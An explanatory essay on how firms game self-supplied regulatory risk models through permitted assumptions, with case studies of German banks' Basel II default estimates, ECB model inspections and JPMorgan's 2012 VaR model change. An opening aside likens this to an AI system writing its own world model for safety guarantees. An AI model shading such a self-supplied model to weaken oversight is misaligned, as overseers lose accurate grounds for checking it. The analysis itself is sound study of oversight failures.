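# Gaming Risk Models Through Permitted Assumptions Instead of Falsified Data

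## What it means to game a model without falsifying data

Many regulators set a firm's obligations with a model that the firm itself has built. A bank estimates how many of its borrowers will default, and the estimate determines how much of its shareholders' money it must hold against the loans. The operator of a nuclear plant works out the highest wave its defences have to stop. A landowner who sells carbon credits estimates how much forest would have disappeared without the sale. When the party that builds a model is also the party whose obligations depend on its output, the model is self-supplied. (An AI system that wrote its own world model, the formal description of its surroundings from which engineers derive a safety guarantee, would be in the same position.)

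A self-supplied model can mislead even when every number in it is true. Whoever builds a model has to decide which years of data to use, what to leave out and where an average will do, and the rules usually allow more than one choice. A supplier games the model when it makes these choices to get the result it wants.

### Why regulators accept self-supplied models

Regulators rely on firms' own models and analysis mainly because firms know things that regulators do not. Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, point out that banks have strong incentives to build good models for their own investment decisions, so a regulator that uses those models may learn more about a bank's risk than it could alone. Gathering the same facts from outside, firm by firm, is expensive and may be impossible. Coglianese and Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation*, argue that leaving the analysis to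 firms can work well when the firms differ greatly and the results are hard to monitor, though they add that it leaves "good management" rather ambiguous. Bamberger (2006) saw regulators increasingly enlisting the judgment of private firms outside banking too, in fields as different as data privacy and homeland security.

A flat rule that demands the same capital for every loan is also insensitive to real risk, so it gives a bank no reason to prefer safe borrowers. Basel II, the international agreement on bank capital that introduced model-based requirements, was meant to fix this by tying capital to the riskiness of the assets (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2025, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*).

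The same sensitivity gives banks a reason to prefer models that produce lower risk estimates. A bank with 8 million in equity can lend 100 million if the requirement is 8 percent, but 160 million if a more optimistic model lowers it to 5 percent. *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2015) analyses this incentive formally, assuming that the bank knows which of several plausible risk models is correct and chooses which one to report. The bank would have no reason to report an optimistic model if the requirement did not depend on the report, and its incentive to do so grows as the requirement responds more steeply. A regulator therefore cannot get the full benefit of risk-sensitive rules without giving banks some incentive to understate risk.

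Leitner and Yilmaz show that a regulator can make outcomes worse by demanding to see every model a firm has. In their example, a bank owes 1 dollar, holds 1 dollar in cash along with some other assets, and can spend the cash on a project that returns 2 dollars or nothing. There are four equally likely states of the world, in which the project's expected net value is −0.8, −0.2, −0.2 and +0.6. Creditors bear part of the loss if the project fails, so the shareholders want to invest in the good state and also in one of the two mildly bad ones. The bank can build a sharp model that identifies the state, or a crude one that shows only whether the worst state has occurred. If the regulator inspects everything, the bank builds only the crude model, gets permission whenever the worst state is ruled out, and invests in three states. If the regulator does not inspect, the bank shows it the crude model,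 keeps the sharp one to itself and skips one of the bad investments. The expected total gain is 5 cents with full inspection and 10 cents without it. With a debt of 80 cents the result reverses, because the bank then builds the sharp model even under full inspection. All this assumes that the regulator can commit in advance to how closely it will inspect, which is a strong assumption. Still, the example gives a respectable reason to tolerate a firm that has more models than it shows, and Leitner and Yilmaz think the reasoning also applies to drug approval.

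### Falsification, error, optimism and gaming

Falsification means reporting data or methods that differ from those obtained or used. The definition in the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Falsification* (2024), which covers research with public health funding, includes both changing data and omitting them, if the omission makes the record inaccurate. So a bank that estimates a default rate from only the last five years of records falsifies its report if it writes that it used "all available years", but not if it writes "the last five years". The companion entry, *Research misconduct* (2024), exempts "honest error or differences of opinion", and most disputes over a model's assumptions can pass as differences of opinion.

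Gaming a model means choosing among permissible assumptions because of the answer they give. A permissible assumption is a modelling choice that the rules do not forbid and that an expert could defend. Using five years of data where the rule demands ten is therefore a breach of the rule rather than gaming, and using an assumption that no expert would defend is just bad modelling. Gaming also differs from honest error and honest optimism. Honest error is a mistake that nobody chose for its result, such as a slip in a formula or a sample that happened to be unrepresentative. Honest optimism is a sincere belief that the favourable assumption is the right one.

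Honest optimism and gaming can produce the same document. Suppose two banks have identical records. At one, an analyst believes that lending standards improved after the last recession, decides that older records no longer describe the customers, and estimates the default rate from recent years. At the other, an analyst tries several periods, sees which gives the lowest rate, and then writes that lending standards improved after the last recession. The two reports could match word for word. A reviewer can check the data, rerun the code and judge the argument, but both reports will pass or fail together because the only difference is why each analyst chose the period. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) makes the general point about scientific papers that a reviewer can judge whether an analysis is valid given the choices behind it, but often cannot tell whether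 the analyst selected those choices from many others because they supported a preferred conclusion.

### Four kinds of choice

Most of the room for gaming lies in four places.

- The data window is the period or subset of records from which the supplier estimates the model. Example: a bank uses five calm years instead of ten mixed ones.
- A parameter estimate is a number that goes into the model as an input. Example: the evidence supports a loss of anywhere from 35 to 45 percent on a defaulted loan, and the bank enters 35.
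- An excluded scenario is a possible event that the model leaves out or gives no weight. Example: a cost forecast for a tunnel assumes that the crews will not hit bad rock.
- A simplification replaces some feature of reality with an average, a constant or a fixed rule. Example: a trading desk assumes that its daily gains and losses follow a bell curve.

Playing down a risk and assuming a bell curve can both do more damage than they appear to. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, write that playing down geological risk can help to get a project approved, and that no other risk is more likely to come back during construction. Colliard cites Goldman Sachs, whose bell-curve models implied in August 2007 that the bank had suffered several "25-sigma" events in a row, losses so extreme that each should have occurred once in 10^135 years. The models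 implied this because the curve gave far too little weight to large losses. The categories of assumption also overlap, since a data window that skips a recession excludes the recession as a scenario.

An invented example shows how far two such choices can move a result. Suppose that a bank's yearly default rates over the past decade were 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 2.4, 2.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 percent. The rules ask for at least five years of data. The mean over all ten years is 0.87 percent, and the last five years give 0.56. The bank also needs the share of a loan that it loses when a borrower defaults, and its records support either 45 percent or 35, depending on how it treats property that it has repossessed but not yet sold. Expected loss is the default rate multiplied by that share:

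| Data window | Loss per default 45% | Loss per default 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years (0.87%) | 0.39% | 0.30% |
| Last five years (0.56%) | 0.25% | 0.20% |

Expected loss falls by half from the top left to the bottom right, or from about 39 million a year to about 20 million on a loan book of 10 billion. Every record is true, and the bank can state both choices openly and give a reason for each. The shorter window reflects its current customers, and the lower loss figure reflects what it expects the property to sell for.

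The average is also more sensitive to the length of the window than it looks. Six years instead of five would have given 0.80 percent, because the sixth year back is the 2.0 percent year. Seven years would have given 1.03 percent, which is higher than the mean of the full decade. Someone with no preference could choose any of these windows, but someone who wants a low number will notice fairly quickly that five years gives a lower one than six or seven.

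### Researcher degrees of freedom and forking paths

Scientists have met the same problem in their own work and described it more exactly than most regulators have. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions a researcher makes while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop collecting, which observations to exclude, which measures to compare and what to control for. In about 30 articles from one psychology journal, they found that the cut-off for discarding responses as "too slow" ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. A researcher could justify any of these cut-offs because none was necessarily wrong.

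To measure the effect, they simulated 15,000 experiments in which no real effect existed. At the conventional significance threshold, a researcher who runs one test on such data will report an effect anyway, a false positive, 5 percent of the time. That rate rises to 9.5 percent if the researcher can choose between two outcome measures, and to 61 percent if the researcher can also add participants after a disappointing result, choose whether to control for gender, and drop one of three experimental groups.

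Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment and "showed" that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger. The data were genuine and the statistics were standard. The first version of the write-up left out a third group of students who heard a different song, a long list of other questions, and the habit of checking the results after every ten or so participants. The effect was significant only after adjusting for the age of each student's father. Simmons and colleagues say that they reported the study truthfully and within the accepted standards of the time. The federal definition of falsification includes omission, so it is arguable whether leaving out the third group qualifies. The answer depends on what readers had a right to assume, and the same test often separates gaming from falsification in regulation.

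In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) think that most researchers neither fix all their analytical choices before seeing the data nor unscrupulously try many combinations and report the best. They perform a single analysis, but their choices depend on the data, and different data would have led to different choices that seemed just as natural. To the researcher, whatever route they take "seems predetermined". One of Gelman and Loken's examples is in effect a dispute about a data window. Two studies in the same journal in the same year looked for effects of women's fertility on behaviour. One counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile and compared them with all the other days. The other used days 7 to 14, compared them with days 17 to 25 and dropped the rest. Both found significant results, and the first team said that its choice of days was standard practice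 in the field.

Making researchers commit to an analysis before they see the data helps a good deal in psychology, because a psychologist rarely knows in advance which choice will produce a significant result. It helps less with self-supplied models. A bank that has had years with default rates of 2.4 and 2.0 percent knows, without running the model, that a window excluding those years will produce a lower estimate. It could publicly commit to a five-year window in advance and still get the low number.

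### Telling gaming from judgment

When one document cannot reveal the motive, many documents together may show that the errors lean in one direction. Flyvbjerg and colleagues compared forecast and actual costs for 258 transport projects worth 90 billion dollars. Costs exceeded the forecast in 86 percent of the projects, and the average overrun across the whole sample was 28 percent. They argue that errors caused only by the difficulty of predicting the future should be close to random. They conclude that the best explanation is "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying", but concede that they lack final proof, which would require asking large numbers of forecasters about their intentions.

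A commentary in Access Magazine (2016) accepts the pattern but disputes the motive. It argues that forecasters convince themselves and then subconsciously arrive at the desired figures, which it considers more insidious than lying. The data on the 258 projects don't rule this out. Errors can even lean one way without any optimism. An event with a 2 percent chance of happening each year will be missing from a ten-year record about 82 percent of the time, so most honest modellers who relied on such a record would underestimate it. Colliard concedes the same about rare losses at banks. Selection has a similar effect in public works, because if governments tend to approve the projects with the lowest estimates, the projects they build will mostly be ones that were underestimated. Errors that lean one way are therefore little more than a reason to look further.

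Discarded alternatives are better evidence. If the bank in the invented example had computed all four figures in the table and submitted the lowest, its working files would show that. Computing all four is also good practice, so the test is the reason the bank gave at the time for rejecting the other three. Simmons and colleagues want authors to list every measure and every experimental group, and to report what the result would have been without their exclusions and adjustments. They do not expect this to stop a determined liar, but an ordinary researcher who left out an inconvenient analysis would now be making a false statement instead of silently omitting something. Applied to a model that a firm supplies itself, the same rule would make it falsification to hide the rejected alternatives. It would also face Leitner and Yilmaz's objection that a firm that must show everything may choose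 to find out less.

An investigator without access to a bank's files can still use Colliard's test, which checks whether the bank's risk estimates vary with its incentives. If low estimates are honest mistakes, they should be unrelated to how thin the bank's capital is, how strong the demand for loans is, or whether the regulator has just tightened the rules. If the bank is choosing its models strategically, the estimates should become more optimistic in all three cases. Incentives may also make estimates too cautious. Studies of banks' models for trading losses found that the risk figures reported before the financial crisis were too cautious, and one study suggested that the reason may have been a rule penalising banks whose losses exceeded their estimates too often. *The limits of model-based regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) found that underreporting of loan risk was larger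 at the German banks that had more to gain from it.

That kind of correlation is hard to explain as an accident. But it doesn't fully distinguish gaming from sincere belief, because people also tend to believe what suits their interests, or their politics when no money is involved. Miao and colleagues describe a study in which 42 research teams analysed the same survey data on immigration and support for the welfare state. Teams that favoured immigration tended to find that it raised support, and teams that opposed it tended to find the reverse (AI agents assigned opposing views split in much the same way). Most of the researchers presumably believed their findings. Whether a bank is sincere hardly matters for setting the capital requirement, since the estimate needs correcting either way, but a regulator would need its files to accuse it of gaming the model.

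## German banks' estimates of loan default

When Basel II took effect in Germany in 2007, the largest banks could start using their own estimates of each borrower's probability of default to set the capital they held against company loans. They could not switch all their loans at once, so for several years the same banks estimated default probabilities both for loans where the estimate affected their capital and for loans where it did not. This makes Germany an unusually good place to see whether the incentive to hold less capital changed the estimates.

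### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

A bank multiplies each loan by a percentage called a risk weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. Its capital must be at least 8 percent of that total. Under Basel II's standard approach, the unsecured part of a loan to a company with no external credit rating has a fixed risk weight of 100 percent, so a loan of 100 euros needs 8 euros of capital. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the risk weight comes from a formula that uses the bank's own estimate of the probability that the borrower will default within a year. Behn and colleagues give the example of the median German estimate, 0.38 percent, which produces a risk weight of 65 percent. The same loan then needs about 5.20 euros of capital.

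The formula converts the default probability for an ordinary year into a default rate for a year so bad that only one in a thousand would be worse:

bad-year default rate = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(PD) + √R × Φ⁻¹(0.999)) ÷ √(1 − R)]

PD is the bank's estimate of the probability of default, Φ is the cumulative bell curve, and R is the correlation regulators set for how strongly borrowers' fortunes move together. The formula then subtracts the ordinary-year default rate, because banks should cover expected losses in other ways. It multiplies the rest by the share of the loan the bank would lose in a default and adjusts for the length of the loan.

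For a large company, an estimated default probability of 0.1 percent gives a bad-year default rate of about 3.4 percent, 1 percent gives 14 percent, and 10 percent gives 41 percent. A graph of capital against default probability is therefore concave, climbing steeply at first and then flattening. This is partly because a bad year can multiply a default rate of 0.1 percent by 34 but cannot multiply a rate of 10 percent by more than ten. Regulators also assumed that safe firms depend more on the general economy than risky ones do, so they set R as high as 0.24 for the safest and as low as 0.12 for the riskiest.

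Because of this curve, lowering an estimate by a given amount saves the most capital on the safest borrowers. Cutting the estimate from 0.2 to 0.1 percent saves about 1.20 euros of capital per 100 euros lent, while cutting it from 2.1 to 2.0 percent saves about 13 cents.

Banks had considerable discretion. They designed the models themselves, subject to a supervisor's approval, and many had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. The models relied mostly on borrowers' accounts but could also include judgments about the quality of a firm's management or its competitive position, and loan officers could override results they found unreasonable. Banks using the "foundation" version of the approach estimated only the default probability, and regulators supplied the other inputs. Banks using the "advanced" version also estimated other inputs, including how much they would lose in a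 default and how much the borrower would owe at the time of default.

### The same firm at two banks

Only 45 of the 1,603 German banks in the study adopted the model-based approach, but they were the largest and made about half of the loans. Each bank submitted a plan for moving its loan portfolios to the new approach within five years. Supervisors examined the models portfolio by portfolio, and the bank had to show that it had already used each model internally for at least three years. Once supervisors approved a model, every loan in that portfolio moved permanently. The bank also had to report default estimates for the portfolios that had not yet moved.

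This schedule made it possible to compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower. A company might borrow from two of the 45 banks when one had already moved the relevant portfolio and the other was still waiting for approval. Both banks had to estimate the same default risk, because a German firm that defaults on one loan generally counts as in default on all of them, but the estimate affected capital only at the bank that had moved its portfolio.

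Behn and colleagues used the German central bank's register of loans of at least 1.5 million euros from 2008 to 2012. For the same firm in the same year, banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29 percent lower when those estimates affected their capital requirements. The 22 percent figure also accounts for differences between banks in each year, so it does not depend on some banks being more optimistic than others. Closing this gap would raise the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent at the median estimate.

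Banks predicted that 1.8 percent of loans under the model-based approach would default in the following year, and 2.6 percent did. For loans still waiting to move to that approach, they predicted 2.6 percent, and 2.2 percent defaulted. Estimates based on past data tend to be too low in a recession, and Germany had one at the start of the period. But the estimates used to calculate capital requirements stayed too low through the recovery as well, while the same banks' estimates for the waiting loans were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards.

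The banks also charged the same firm roughly one to two percentage points more on loans under the model-based approach. It is hard to see why a bank would do that if it believed its own lower estimate of default. This is the study's most direct evidence of what the banks believed, but it is also some of the most limited. The same-firm comparison uses 1,677 observations, and the register does not record interest rates, so Behn and colleagues inferred them from repayment patterns and each firm's total interest payments. The inferred rates closely matched the true ones in a small sample where they knew the true rates.

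### The missing 34.7 billion euros

To see how much capital was at stake, the study divided the model-based loans into four equal-sized groups by reported default probability, then replaced each group's reported probability with its actual default rate in the Basel formula. The amounts below are in billions of euros and cover only the unsecured part of the loans.

| Reported default probability | Unsecured loans | Capital on reported estimates | Capital on actual defaults | Increase |
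|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.1% | 580 | 10.8 | 35.1 | 226% |
| About 0.1–0.4% | 147 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 100% |
| About 0.4–1.1% | 121 | 8.0 | 11.4 | 42% |
| Above about 1.1% | 156 | 21.1 | 22.3 | 6% |
| All | 1,003 | 45.6 | 80.3 | 76% |

If their estimates had matched actual defaults, the banks would have needed another 34.7 billion euros of capital. Most of that comes from the loans they rated safest, where the average estimate was 0.06 percent but 0.53 percent defaulted. The corrected total of 80.3 billion euros is almost exactly 8 percent of the loans, which is what the fixed risk weight of 100 percent would have required. On this calculation, using the banks' models reduced the capital required for these loans only because the estimates were too low.

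The first row probably overstates the problem. Even if every bank made honest random errors, sorting loans by the reported estimate would put many of the accidental underestimates in the lowest group, and the curve then magnifies those errors. Sorting can't explain the whole shortfall, because the average estimate across all the loans was also too low. But I would still treat 34.7 billion as a rough figure, and the study itself calls it a "back-of-the-envelope calculation".

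### Where the estimates were lowest

Behn and colleagues ran several tests of the kind that Colliard proposes, to see whether banks shaded their estimates most where it paid most.

Banks underestimated default probabilities more for safe firms, because required capital rises faster with default probability when that probability is low. For firms with below-median default probabilities, estimates that counted towards capital were about 30 percent lower than other banks' estimates for the same firm. For riskier firms, the gap was about 12 percent. Banks with little capital to spare also had more to gain from low estimates. They reported lower probabilities than better-capitalised banks for the same firm in the same year, by about 2 percent for each percentage point of difference in their capital ratios. In the quarter of loans made by the best-capitalised banks, the underestimation disappeared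 and even reversed. Banks that earned more of their income from lending also reported lower estimates.

The evidence on discretion is more mixed. Under the advanced approach, where banks chose more of the inputs, risk weights were lower than under the foundation approach although losses were higher. But from 2010 to 2012, default probabilities were less accurate under the foundation approach. The study's explanation is that a bank with several inputs to choose from can understate the ones that are harder to check, such as the loss in a default, instead of the default probability. This is plausible, but the sample was too small to confirm the difference between the approaches with the stricter same-firm comparison.

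### New loans and old ones

When an existing borrower's loan moved to the model-based approach and the bank reassessed the firm, the bank's default estimate did not change significantly. This looks at first like evidence in the banks' favor, because a bank that wanted lower capital requirements could apparently have cut the estimate at that point.

Banks' underestimation of defaults was concentrated in new loans. Under the model-based approach, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by more than estimates for loans made in the year before it. The gap was about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and about 1 point in 2010. There was no significant difference between the two groups among loans still under the standard approach.

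Behn and colleagues think banks exploiting their discretion under supervision would produce this pattern. A supervisor who has last year's estimate for a firm will notice if it drops as soon as the bank's capital requirement depends on it. A new loan has no such history. The bank could not alter an approved model without permission, but it could omit unfavourable soft information from the inputs, such as a loan officer's doubts about the firm's management. Each omission would be a matter of judgment, and Behn and colleagues say they are not accusing the banks of fraud.

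This is still an inference from results, because the data contain the estimates but not the models or the discussions behind them. Nobody can identify a particular assumption that a particular bank chose for its effect. Research on trading-risk models examines such choices more directly. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova found in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks* that using more than the required year of data was associated with risk estimates about 50 percent higher, and that banks with little equity were less likely to make such cautious choices.

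### Could something else explain it?

A bank can end up with low estimates without deliberately lowering any of them. Suppose three banks honestly estimate a firm's default probability at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 percent. The first needs the least capital for the loan, so it can offer the best terms and win the business, and the register records 0.3. Economists call this a winner's curse. It would explain why the problem appeared in new loans while old estimates did not change. It does not fit the interest rates, since a bank that won customers through optimism should have charged them less. Behn and colleagues rely on that point but concede that a winner's curse may still have played some part. Because they had so few interest rates, it remains the most serious alternative to their explanation.

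Other explanations do worse:

- Banks might have moved their most optimistic models across first. But supervisors wanted models with a good record first, and the approved models were in fact better at telling which borrowers would default. Early selection would also have affected old loans as much as new ones.
- The rules might have been too rigid, leaving banks stuck with approved models that they knew to be out of date. In that case more freedom should have helped, yet the gap between risk weights and losses was wider under the advanced approach.
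- The higher interest rates might have paid for a tendency of these loans to default together in bad times. Such loans should then have defaulted less than others in good times, but they defaulted more in both.
- Supervisors might have known about the low estimates and tolerated them to encourage lending. Their later speeches and reforms suggest that they were surprised and unhappy.

The study cannot show why supervisors missed the problem. They may have been too close to the banks, or they may simply have had to check hundreds of models one at a time without seeing the interest rates on the loans.

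### Evidence from American banks

Large American loans often have several lenders, each of which estimates the same borrower's default probability. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used this to compare fifteen large banks between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities for the same loan. The difference between a low-capital and a high-capital bank could reach one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets for a typical loan by 33 percent. The pattern remained after they adjusted for each bank's usual level of optimism, so it was not just that banks with a greater appetite for risk hold less capital and also give lower estimates. Low-capital banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, which fits the German finding that banks charged interest for risks they did not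 report.

Shading was greatest for the safest borrowers in the German study and for riskier borrowers in the US study. Both sets of researchers say the concave curve predicts their result. Behn and colleagues reason that a small cut in the default estimate saves the most capital on a safe borrower, while Plosser and Santos reason that a bank needs a bigger cut on a risky borrower to save the same amount. If the curve can support either prediction, finding more shading among safe firms is weaker evidence of gaming than Behn and colleagues suggest. The link between shading and thin capital, which appears in both countries, is better evidence.

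Firestone and Rezende (2013) are more cautious in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* They compared the estimates of nine large American banks in May 2011 and found that two banks' default probabilities for the same loan typically differed by 0.17 percentage points, when the median probability was only 0.36 percent. But few banks' default probabilities were consistently high or low. The banks did differ consistently in their estimates of the loss after a default, with one about 13 percentage points below the median bank and another about 17 points above it. On an identical portfolio, the bank with the highest loss estimates would have needed twice as much capital as the one with the lowest.

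Some of that difference probably reflected what the banks believed. Banks that expected larger losses on a loan also took smaller shares of it, as they would if they trusted their own figures. None of the nine banks yet had permission to use its estimates for capital requirements, so they had less incentive to bias them than banks in Germany did.

### The European Central Bank's inspections

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, began inspecting their risk models on a large scale in 2016. The ECB's *Targeted Review of Internal Models* (2021) covers 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks. Inspectors found more than 5,800 shortcomings that needed attention and rated about 30 percent of them highly severe.

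The inspectors concluded that banks could generally keep using their models, but imposed restrictions on many of them, such as minimum values for estimated losses. Together with model changes that the ECB approved during the review, these restrictions were expected to raise the risk-weighted assets covered by the inspected models by 12 percent, or about 275 billion euros. At a capital requirement of 8 percent, that increase corresponds to about 22 billion euros of capital, compared with the 34.7 billion in the German study. The two figures measure different things, because the inspectors mostly tested models against the rules, while the German researchers tested estimates against defaults. The ECB figure also leaves out changes banks would later make in response to other instructions, and some banks had already improved their models before the inspectors arrived.

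Many of the findings were not evidence of gaming. The ECB cautions that some arose because national supervisors had interpreted the same requirements differently, or because nobody had explained clearly how to apply them. A bank that had followed its national supervisor's interpretation for years could still receive a finding.

The review shows how much discretion the rules left banks. In models of loans to households and small businesses, 29 percent of the default estimates used at least ten years of data, and two-thirds used no data from before 2007. Banks in the same country chose different years to represent a downturn for the same type of loan. Some counted unsold repossessed property at its full value, while others reduced the value or waited for the sale.

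The ECB's response to a shortcoming depended heavily on how precise the rule was. It often told banks to document, analyse or justify their choices better when they were free to design their own approach, but was more likely to tell them to change their calculation when the rule prescribed one.

The review gives two invented examples. In the first, a bank's seven yearly default rates average 3.1 percent, but the bank divides all its defaults by all its borrowers over the seven years and gets 2.7 percent. The rule requires the average of the yearly rates, so the bank has to change its calculation. In the second, a bank uses data from 2013 to 2017, when its default rate averaged 0.8 percent, although the average from 2005 to 2017 was 1.6 percent. The shorter window meets the five-year minimum but leaves out the bad years. European guidelines require the data to represent the likely range of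 default rates, so the bank has to justify its window or change it. If the choice seems reasonable but is poorly explained, the bank only has to improve the explanation.

The arithmetic error lowers the estimate by about an eighth and the choice of window halves it, but only the error automatically leads to a correction. Inspectors could still order a change if a bank had no good justification for its choice, and could restrict a model at once if it clearly understated the capital needed. But a bank that could defend a favourable assumption well might satisfy them by documenting it better.

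Moving supervision further from the banks seems to have made some difference. In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) found that banks under the ECB had to increase their capital for loans to the same firm, relative to banks that stayed under local supervisors. The ECB-supervised banks' risk models also became somewhat less informative.

### The output floor

In 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes the international banking agreements, agreed to set stricter minimum values for default estimates and to stop banks from using their own loss estimates for some types of loan. It also agreed on an output floor, which means the total risk-weighted assets a bank uses can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give, however low the bank's models put them.

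The floor limits the benefit of optimistic assumptions without anyone having to prove that a bank chose them for that reason. The German loans give a rough idea of its strength. The standard approach would have required about 80.2 billion euros of capital for their unsecured part, so a floor of 72.5 percent would have required 58.2 billion. That is 12.6 billion more than the banks' estimates implied, but only a little over a third of the shortfall. (The real floor applies to each bank's total, so a bank with higher risk weights elsewhere might not have had to add anything.)

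A bank above the floor can still reduce the capital it must hold by lowering its default estimates. Once it reaches the floor, lower estimates bring no further reduction, but the bank is then effectively back under a flat rule.

The agreement has no force in a jurisdiction until that jurisdiction writes it into its own rules, and the ECB noted in April 2021 that the new restrictions on models did not yet apply. Mariathasan and colleagues note that the US Federal Reserve proposed in 2023 to go further and stop large banks from using internal models for credit risk, while still allowing them for trading risk.

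## JPMorgan's change of trading-risk model in 2012

The German study compared estimates but could not show whether anyone had chosen an assumption for its effect. In the JPMorgan Chase case, investigators had emails that could show this. The bank lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on a portfolio of credit derivatives, after the office that ran the portfolio replaced its risk model. The old model had just put the office over its risk limit.

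The emails come from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the record of a hearing on the losses. Carl Levin, the subcommittee's chairman, also set out its findings in a letter to bank regulators from the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (2012). (The date on the letter must be a slip, because it describes the hearing of March 2013.)

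Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the amount that a portfolio's losses should stay within, with a given probability such as 95 percent, over a set period, usually a day. If a portfolio has a one-day 95 percent VaR of 100 million dollars, its owner should expect to lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty.

### A cheaper way to reduce measured risk

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's excess deposits. Its London staff ran the Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a set of swaps that were in effect bets on the creditworthiness of companies. Some swaps followed an index of many companies, while others, called tranches, covered only a slice of the losses on an index. The portfolio's notional value, the face value of its contracts, grew from $4 billion at the start of 2011 to $51 billion by the end of that year and $157 billion by the end of March 2012.

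In December 2011 senior managers told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets. The traders estimated that doing this by getting rid of positions would cost between 400 and 516 million dollars. Javier Martin-Artajo, who ran credit and equity trading, suggested to the head of the office, Ina Drew, that they also change three of the models. He expected the model changes to cut risk-weighted assets by 7 billion dollars and the position changes to cut them by 2 billion.

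A January presentation put the portfolio's risk-weighted assets at $20.9 billion under the office's own model. The bank's standard model had given an average of $40.3 billion for December. Patrick Hagan, the office's lead quantitative analyst, had supplied the lower figure, but he later told the subcommittee it was "not realistic" because the bank's central modelling team might never accept his changes.

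### Four days over the limit

Hagan had started work on a new VaR model in the early summer of 2011, after Martin-Artajo asked him for one that would give lower results. In October Martin-Artajo also asked for a version to calculate the 95 percent VaR that the bank used for daily risk management and published in its filings to investors. The bank used a separate 99 percent model for its regulators. Hagan said he was under pressure and finished the job in two months.

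There was a respectable case for a new model. Hagan pointed out that losses should have exceeded the old model's VaR on about 5 days in 100 but had not done so once in the previous year. The expected number in a year of 250 trading days is 12 or 13. If the days were independent, the chance of none would be about three in a million. Bad days tend to cluster, so the true chance is higher, but this is still decent evidence that the old model was too cautious in 2011. It is much weaker evidence about the portfolio of early 2012, which was growing very quickly.

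In January 2012 the office exceeded both its own VaR limit and the limit for the entire bank for four days in a row. According to a bank presentation on market risk limits, a unit over its limit had to start reducing its exposure immediately unless the people responsible for the limit approved an exception. The office's staff pushed for approval of the new model instead. On 20 January they estimated that it would cut the VaR of the tranche book by 44 percent, and an internal email advised keeping "the pressure on our friends in Model Validation".

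In another email, the writer estimated that the new model would put the whole office's VaR at about $76 million based on the positions of 26 January, while the bank was reporting more than $115 million. The writer expected final approval on Monday, 30 January, and concluded that "limit issues should therefore cease". The bank's Model Review Group approved the model despite open questions about how it worked and how the office would implement it. On its first day in use, the model cut the portfolio's VaR by 50 percent.

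The traders then bought billions of dollars more in credit derivatives. According to the subcommittee, the old model would have shown the larger portfolio breaching both limits again, but the new one showed no further breaches.

Changing a model after it produces an unwelcome estimate causes bias even if the replacement is just as good. Suppose two models are each equally likely to be 20 percent too high or 20 percent too low, with unrelated errors. A bank keeps the first model if its estimate is low and switches to the second if it is high. The bank's estimate will be too low three times out of four, and its average error will be minus 10 percent. This happens even if the bank switches without seeing the second model's estimate, whereas JPMorgan had seen its new model's estimates before switching.

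### The return to the old model

In May 2012, after billions of dollars in losses, JPMorgan withdrew the new model and went back to the old one. The office's VaR nearly doubled. When the subcommittee plotted the two models' results together, it judged the old one much more accurate. In September the bank introduced a third model, which lowered VaR by about 20 percent for both the office and the whole bank. The subcommittee did not investigate the reasons for that change, so it might have been a real improvement.

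Another of the bank's models, the comprehensive risk measure, estimates with 99 percent confidence how much a portfolio could lose over a year of severe market stress. At the end of February it put the office's potential loss at 6.3 billion dollars, more than 300 percent higher than it had been less than seven weeks earlier. A senior risk manager in the office called the result "garbage", but at the hearing he agreed that it had turned out to be accurate.

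That slightly overstates how well the model did, because a loss that was supposed to be extremely unlikely occurred within the year, in fairly calm credit markets. But the warning came before the very large trades of late March. It also came from a model built by JPMorgan's central Quantitative Research team, whereas the new VaR model came from the office whose trading it was supposed to limit. In early March Martin-Artajo proposed changing the comprehensive risk measure, as the office had already done with VaR. Hagan started on a revision, but it is unclear whether the bank adopted any of it.

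### Dividing the portfolio for the capital calculation

On 21 March Hagan emailed colleagues about a different way to lower the bank's capital requirement. The comprehensive risk measure applied to the book of tranches, and the incremental risk charge, another model, to the book of index swaps. Hagan wanted to "optimize the firm-wide capital charge" by treating the two books as one and then dividing them wherever the total charge was lowest. He thought the bank might be leaving 6.3 billion dollars "on the table".

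Suppose, for example, that a bank has a tranche position that would lose 100 million dollars if companies' credit worsened. It also has an index position that would gain 80 million if credit worsened and lose 80 million if it improved. If the positions are in separate books, and each model covers only its own book, the bank needs capital for 180 million in possible losses, 100 million on the tranche and 80 million on the index. If both are in the same book, the 80 million gain offsets most of the 100 million loss, and the largest possible loss is 20 million. The bank has not bought or sold anything, and it would make or lose the same amount as before.

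In this example the lower number is better because the two positions offset each other. But Hagan proposed more than recognising real hedges. He wrote that the split should be "a matter of labeling for the capital calculations", separate from any natural division that helped people think about the positions. He denied that this was regulatory arbitrage. He thought the rules contained too many arbitrary factors to reflect the bank's risks, so the bank should simply find the best result of "an immensely arbitrary and complicated formula".

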